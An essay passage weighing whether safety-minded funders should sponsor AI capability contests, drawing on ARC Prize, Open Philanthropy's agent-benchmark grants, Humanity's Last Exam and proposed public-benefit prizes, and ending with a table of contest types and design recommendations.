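Estimates of G would improve with larger experiments. Gundlach and colleagues ran theirs on up to about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and extrapolated the results to 10²³, 100,000 times more. Tadepalli considers the rate of efficiency progress the most valuable thing to measure for his own question, whether AI progress could become self-sustaining, because it accounts for 45% of his uncertainty. For a contest, that rate matters much less than k, and a sponsor could start estimating k cheaply by asking the runners-up how close they were.

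## Should safety-minded funders avoid sponsoring capability contests?

By the estimates above, one contest speeds up frontier progress by a day or two on average. The speedup applies only to advances that arrive before someone else would have found the winning method. Most sponsors would welcome it or not care. But a safety-minded funder, meaning a donor or foundation whose main aim in AI is to reduce the risks of advanced systems, has to consider whether even a day's speedup is too much.

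### Small speedups and large stakes

The argument for abstaining is that even a small speedup could do great harm. Suppose one more year of preparation would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everybody by one percentage point. A speedup of 1.5 days would then raise the chance by about 0.004 points, or 4 in 100,000. Multiplied by 8 billion people, that is about 330,000 expected deaths, which far outweighs the benefit of a more interesting leaderboard.

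This estimate is too pessimistic because the speedup is temporary. If the dangerous system is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, it has only about a 5% chance of arriving during the 180 days when the contest's method gives a lead. That reduces the estimate to about 16,000 expected deaths, which is still a lot.

The bigger problem is that stakes this large also magnify small benefits. If the contest helped governments or companies notice a danger sooner, and this lowered the chance of catastrophe by just 0.0002 points, the benefit would cancel the harm. Nobody can measure effects that small. A person who expects AI to cure diseases could also use the same arithmetic to argue for speeding AI up, since roughly 170,000 people die every day. The arithmetic is a good reason to take a tiny speedup seriously, but the funder still has to judge whether the contest does more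 good than harm.

The speedup is small mainly because the laboratories would soon find most methods themselves, but that could change. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

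If the laboratories slowed down, they would take longer to rediscover a contest's method, so the contest would matter more. The contest's entrants would also not be bound by any agreement among the companies. But an agreement on pace needs tests that everybody trusts, which makes measurement more valuable. So far the two companies have committed only to the outside evaluators.

### What else the money could buy

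A $2 million purse would pay ten safety researchers $200,000 each for a year. Their work could matter much more than the contestants' because safety is a much smaller field. If the world spent $200 million a year on safety research (an invented round number), another $2 million would add 1%, or at most about 3.7 days of progress. Spent on a capability contest, the same $2 million would advance frontier AI by less than 6 hours, by the earlier estimate.

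Opportunity cost is a better reason not to sponsor a contest than the risk of speeding up frontier progress, at least when the contest pays people to raise a score. Even if contests had no effect on the frontier, the funder would have spent the money on something that didn't help.

The opportunity-cost argument against sponsoring capability contests applies only to money that would otherwise go to safety. Mike Knoop, for example, wouldn't necessarily have given ARC Prize's money to safety research. If safety-minded funders refused to sponsor these contests, other sponsors could still pay for them. Funders also can't always turn money into good safety research, because there may not be enough good researchers looking for grants. A funder who thinks that better tests reduce risk may regard a benchmark as safety work, in which case there is no trade-off.

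### When safety work makes AI more capable

A capability externality is a gain in general AI capability that is a side effect of work done for another purpose. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, describe a researcher who wants to improve a model's score on a safety measure. She could raise that score alone, or build a smarter model that does better on that measure and everything else. They consider the second result ambiguous, since a smarter model may make fewer mistakes but can also do more damage.

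Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, in which a model has to flag inputs unlike those it was trained on. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, so a researcher can improve detection just by making the model more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to show that a method improves detection by more than the extra accuracy would predict. As a more cautious option, they suggest avoiding gains in general capability altogether.

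By that standard, a general capability contest is a bad use of safety money, because it pays directly for the capability progress that safety researchers should avoid producing by accident. A sponsor could object that we need more capable systems to study their dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers can rely on the rest of the field to build those systems, since work on general capabilities is "obviously not neglected". This reply is also strong when applied to contests, because researchers would still have powerful models to study if ARC Prize closed.

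The number of people already working on general capabilities weakens the case against sponsorship, because the more there are, the less a contest adds. A safety-minded funder can accept that capability work isn't worth paying for without believing that one contest does much harm.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered a closely related problem in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, and explaining why a network works might help somebody build a better one. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that there was no general answer. They recommended weighing how much each result helps safety against how much it helps capability, and showing risky results to a few trusted people first.

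Two reasons for caution about publishing capabilities research also apply to contests. Nobody can take back a method after publishing it. And a few results have most of the impact, so five harmless papers are little evidence that the sixth will be harmless. ARC Prize requires teams to release their methods to collect prize money. This is good for open science, but the rule applies equally to a trick for grid puzzles and to a general training improvement like the Muon optimizer.

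Many commenters on the interpretability post thought it was too cautious. One argued that publishing was clearly good for relative progress because so few people worked on interpretability compared with capabilities. The same commenter thought that researchers who weren't trying to advance capabilities probably didn't need to worry about doing so by accident. These are decent arguments for publishing interpretability research, but they don't justify sponsoring a capability prize, whose entrants are trying to advance capabilities.

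The commenters also disagreed about the size of the effect. One thought field-wide norms might change the speed of progress by about 10%, while another doubted that more than a few individuals had a substantial effect. Both could be right, because a single funder who turns down ARC Prize changes almost nothing, while a norm that all funders followed might change more. But safety-minded funders supply only a small part of the money in AI.

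The worry about interpretability drew on a real case. In late 2022, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published H3, a language-model design meant to be faster than the Transformer. They used small diagnostic tasks, one of them from Anthropic's interpretability research, to find what earlier fast designs couldn't do, then designed H3 to do it. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, people in AI safety worried on Twitter that interpretability had advanced capabilities, which helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post. A commenter there thought H3 shouldn't change anybody's mind much in either direction.

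H3 also matters for anyone who pays for tests. The researchers used the diagnostic tasks to guide what they built, and a benchmark could speed up AI in this way without a prize.

### Prestige and credibility

A sponsor gives a contest respectability as well as money, and the Victorian farm shows suggest that prestige affects behaviour more than cash does. If a foundation known for worrying about AI sponsors a capability contest, a talented student might conclude that even people worried about AI admire those who raise scores.

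In the interpretability debate, one commenter warned against seeking the approval of capabilities researchers, who will mostly approve of work that helps them go faster. Similarly, a safety group that enters famous contests to win respect may gradually start choosing projects to suit the judges.

The argument is weaker for a contest that is already famous. ARC Prize gets its prestige from the laboratories that report their scores, so another sponsor would add little. The argument is stronger for a new contest, where the founding sponsor's reputation may attract the first serious entrants.

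Sponsoring capability contests could also hurt a funder's credibility. If a foundation asks governments to slow AI down while paying people to speed it up, its opponents can easily point out the contradiction. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, partly to gain influence over the lab's approach to safety, and critics were still bringing up the grant years later. The public may not distinguish between a prize for solving a benchmark and a grant for building one.

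Funders can limit this damage by explaining what they are doing and why. They may also gain credibility with AI researchers by paying for good tests, including tests that current models fail.

### Open Philanthropy's agent benchmarks

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks to test AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. It wanted the benchmarks to show whether agents were close to replacing professionals, causing disasters or greatly speeding up research, including AI research. Grants ran from $0.3 million to $3 million, and Open Philanthropy closed the programme in July 2024 after giving out $25 million. Although these were grants rather than prizes, they raise the same question of whether the funding speeds up AI progress.

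Ajeya Cotra, who led the programme, thought it would speed up AI. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023), she gave two reasons. A good test might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or it might help researchers improve their designs faster. She thought the benefits outweighed the harm from faster progress, because if powerful AI was coming soon, the tests would convince people of it, and companies and governments could tie precautions to what the systems could do.

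Cotra was also worried about the unilateralist's curse. If twenty funders each consider a harmful project, the one who most overrates it will go ahead, even if the other nineteen would have stopped it. To check that she wasn't that funder, she surveyed 47 experienced people in AI safety, of whom 30 replied. Eleven were positive about the programme, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. About 37% said their first instinct was to feel torn.

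The survey was a reasonable check, but Cotra chose the recipients, her employer was a major funder in their field, and the replies weren't anonymous. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, though, 25 of the 47 recipients would still have been in favour.

More importantly, the survey asked people to ignore opportunity cost. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the most favourable answer available, added that he was about 50% confident that Cotra had something better to do with her time. The result is good evidence that safety people thought the tests would do more good than harm, but it can't show that they thought the tests were the best use of $25 million.

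The main disagreements are clearer in some of the written replies to Cotra than in the totals. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said there was no workable plan for what to do when a test revealed a dangerous capability, and he feared that tests would create a false sense of security. If he is right, the benefit could be close to zero, and even a small speedup would outweigh it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought that a grant for a $5 million run to train models on a wide variety of games would be bad, but that grants for experiments costing less than about $1 million were probably good.

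Open Philanthropy wouldn't consider proposals whose main purpose was to design better agents, though it accepted that some grantees would improve their agents while producing baseline scores. Two of the grants led to an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*. Open Philanthropy had recommended $1,045,620 for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan at Princeton and $547,452 for one led by Graham Neubig at Carnegie Mellon. Both professors also built agents, and Neubig had co-founded a company whose main product was an open-source coding agent.

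A commenter named Owen gave the best reply. He wrote that it can make sense to pay people for the good part of their work if you can check that they did it, and that a benchmark is unusually easy to check. He accepted that a benchmark could speed up research by giving researchers a target, but he expected them to find another one anyway, whereas the help in understanding AI would be new. He was still mildly sceptical about the grants because he suspected that most such projects turn out underwhelming.

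Neubig's group later published TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm in which agents do the work of engineers, managers and accountants. The best agent in the first tests finished 24% of the tasks, and it ran on software that Neubig's company was developing. The benchmark gave outsiders a useful measure of agents' abilities when many people were predicting that agents would soon replace office workers. It also gave agent developers, including Neubig, a realistic list of what to fix.

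Tests on real work could be more convincing than games, but they are also better practice material for a laboratory that wants to sell an agent. ARC's games are probably less convincing and less useful as practice. Open Philanthropy held games to a higher standard than tests on real work because nobody can say what a given score on a game implies about the economy. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, sceptics and people worried about AI broadly agreed on how fast benchmark scores would rise, which suggests that they disagreed about what the scores meant.

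Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, says it also spent $2 million on related research, including an expert panel that forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. In its next call for proposals, in 2025, it asked for tests more closely tied to catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* gives three reasons, the first of which is that many proposed policies depend on knowing what AI systems can do. For example, a company might promise to pause training if a model passes a certain test. That promise is worthless without the test, so this is the best argument for funding measurement.

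### Paying for hard questions

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and Scale AI, which sells training data to laboratories, offered $500,000 in prizes for questions to go into a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. The best 50 questions would earn $5,000 each, and the next 500 would earn $500 each. A question reached human reviewers only if leading models had failed to answer it. The organisers refused questions about weapons.

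The money therefore went to people who made the test harder, not to people who raised scores. About 1,000 contributors produced a final set of 2,500 questions, on which the leading models of early 2025 scored below 10%. The organisers said the exam would give scientists and policymakers a common reference point. Google also used it to advertise Gemini 3 Pro, announcing a score of 37.5% when it released the model in November 2025.

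In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that high-quality benchmarks make research goals concrete and "spur large community research efforts". An exam in mathematics, physics and biology tests general capability, so by Hendrycks's own account it might encourage research that safety-minded people should be careful about. His defenders can reply that the laboratories were going to improve on academic questions anyway. I expect the effect on the frontier to be small, because the companies already had plenty of difficult questions and could afford to buy more.

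The critics mostly complained about accuracy. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. The organisers' own check put the figure at about 18%. Accepting only questions that the models failed probably made this worse, since a model will usually fail a question with a wrong answer key. An inaccurate test has less public benefit to offset any acceleration it causes.

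Tournaments for forecasting bots are harder to classify. Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, began quarterly contests for AI forecasters in July 2024, with $30,000 in prizes per contest. In the first year, a team of professional forecasters beat the bots in every contest. Metaculus also found that the choice of language model mattered more than the software entrants built around it, so the contests probably did more to measure the laboratories' models than to improve them.

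A safety-minded funder might like AI forecasting contests because good forecasts could help governments prepare for AI. But prediction is part of planning, and an agent that plans better could be more dangerous. Still, among contests that pay for high scores, these are some of the easier ones to defend, because the prizes are small, the questions test a fairly specific skill, and cheating is very hard when the questions are about unresolved events.

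### Entrants with doubts

Some people who enter capability contests worry about AI themselves, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. For his 2024 ARC entry, GPT-4o wrote roughly 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, and his software kept the ones that fitted the examples. The entry solved about 50% of a public set of puzzles, far more than GPT-4o did with a plain prompt.

A critic could say that a safety researcher had shown everybody how to get more out of a commercial model. The defence is that the general idea was old, since DeepMind's AlphaCode had filtered large numbers of generated programs in 2022, and that the result was useful for safety testing. If a simple search can multiply a model's score, a safety test that uses only plain prompts may badly underestimate the model's abilities. Much of the public argument was instead about whether the score meant that language models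 could reason.

Another possible entrant in the same contest was unsure whether to compete. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that getting AI right mattered more than getting it quickly. Because winners had to publish their code, he thought a good entry might stop a few companies from gaining too much power, but might also make it easier for somebody to build biological weapons with an open model that had no safeguards. He leaned towards taking part, and said he would have liked to consult a prediction market.

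A contest's effect on power and misuse could matter more than its effect on the speed of AI progress. A contest can change who can use a capability without advancing the frontier. Open entries are an advantage for a funder worried mostly about concentrated power, but a funder worried about weapons should be more wary of them.

Nicky Case, who also writes introductory guides to AI safety, and Danger present their puzzle solver as an example of a safer direction for AI. A person can read every step of the solver's reasoning, because it consists of short programs instead of millions of numbers. Case and Danger argue that AI with more of these readable parts would be more secure, and that cheap methods that run on ordinary computers would help spread power.

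This is an argument for differential technological development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A funder could use a contest to support methods that people can inspect, even if they score worse at first. But Case and Danger also sketch how language models could turn themselves into hybrids with readable parts, in a way that suits companies' commercial incentives. If that worked, the hybrids might be both easier to understand and more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly worried that developers would quickly modify interpretable designs by trial and error until nobody could interpret them any more.

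I think a contest for readable methods is still a better choice than an ordinary capability contest, because laboratories have less reason to develop such methods. But the sponsor would have to score readability, which is much harder than counting solved puzzles.

### Prizes for public benefit

A funder could avoid most of these problems by rewarding AI that does something useful. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) proposes prizes of at least $1 million for each of 18 milestones, including a tool that helps people learn new job skills quickly, a practical method for auditing AI systems, and an assistant that takes over scientists' paperwork.

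They want wealthy technologists to pay through philanthropy. They would also fund research centres for three to five years to work on the harder topics. A centre couldn't win the prize for its own topic, so it would have a reason to help other teams.

Cuéllar and colleagues' evidence for prizes is a list of 18 past examples. Sponsors awarded 12 of them, after a median of three years. Two failed, one was partly awarded and three were still running. Cuéllar and colleagues call this a high success rate. But 15 of the 18 come from one organisation, XPRIZE, and although an award shows that somebody reached the target, it doesn't show that the prize helped them reach it sooner.

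The better argument for these prizes is that they can reward useful work that the market neglects. A tool that helps nurses in a region without enough doctors may do a lot of good but earn very little. A prize that gets someone to build it does more good than one that adds a few points to a puzzle benchmark score, and the tool could use existing models.

Some of the milestones are broader. A system that works as a scientist's collaborator would need broad reasoning ability, and one that could help with biology could probably help with AI research. Andy Konwinski, one of the co-authors, is behind the Laude Institute, the non-profit that planned to support many of the prizes. He also launched the K Prize, which offers $1 million for the first open model to solve more than 90% of a fresh set of software problems. The winner of the first round solved 7.5%. Using fresh problems makes the test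 more reliable, but models that are better at software engineering would also help a laboratory speed up its own research.

### Four kinds of contest

The arguments for and against sponsorship depend on what the sponsor rewards.

| Kind of contest | Example | Main risk of acceleration | What the public gains | Safer design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | ARC Prize | New methods, and more attention from laboratories | A well-known measure of progress | Fund the test without a prize for solving it |
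| Training efficiency | NanoGPT speedrun | Methods that work on almost any language model | Some evidence of how fast training improves | Hard to find without defeating the purpose |
| Measurement only | Humanity's Last Exam | A target for laboratories to train on | Evidence for governments and forecasters | Hidden tasks and checked answers |
| Narrow public benefit | Prizes proposed by Cuéllar and colleagues | Spillover from broad tasks | A useful tool | Existing models, judged on results in the field |

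Safety-minded funders should generally avoid sponsoring training-efficiency contests. The speedrun is the only contest here with a clear record of producing a method that developers of very large models adopted, and any method that cuts the cost of training helps almost every kind of AI. People also compete for free, so a sponsor can't claim that its money is needed to produce the useful information. One possible exception is a contest to make safety methods cheaper, for example by cutting the computing that a monitoring system needs.

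General capability contests are less worrying, but ARC's prize is hard to justify with safety money because the hidden puzzles would be useful without it. A safety-minded funder who likes the test could pay for the puzzles alone. If the funder does support the contest, it could reward readable methods or good explanations instead of the highest score.

The sponsor could also change the rule about publishing. Before releasing a winning method, it could follow Hendrycks and Mazeika and check whether the method also improves a model on ordinary tasks unrelated to the contest. If it does, a small group could review the method first, as Hobbhahn and Chan recommend; otherwise the sponsor could publish everything. Entrants who want credit for their work would dislike the review, and it would achieve little if several laboratories were already close to the same idea. It would also remove much of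 the contest's value to open science, so a sponsor might reasonably decide it isn't worth the trouble.

The case for sponsorship is strongest for measurement contests. The sponsor should pay people to write tasks and find errors, and offer no prizes for high scores. It could also keep the tasks private, which stops laboratories from training on them directly. But outsiders can't check private tasks, and FutureHouse had to read the exam's questions to make its complaint. A sensible compromise is to publish a sample, let independent experts check the rest, and replace the tasks regularly.

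Coefficient Giving wants tests that "resist saturation", so that they stay informative as models improve. The drawback is that such tests also give developers a target for longer. The funder should care most about whether somebody will act on the results. If a company or government has already said what it will do when a model reaches a certain score, the test is probably worth a small speedup in AI progress.

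The most useful rule for public-benefit prizes is to let entrants use any model already on sale. A team that can build a teaching tool on an existing model has little reason to train a better one. The sponsor can judge the tool by whether pupils learn more in a randomised trial. A trial is slower and more expensive than a benchmark, but it is much harder to win by making a model generally smarter.
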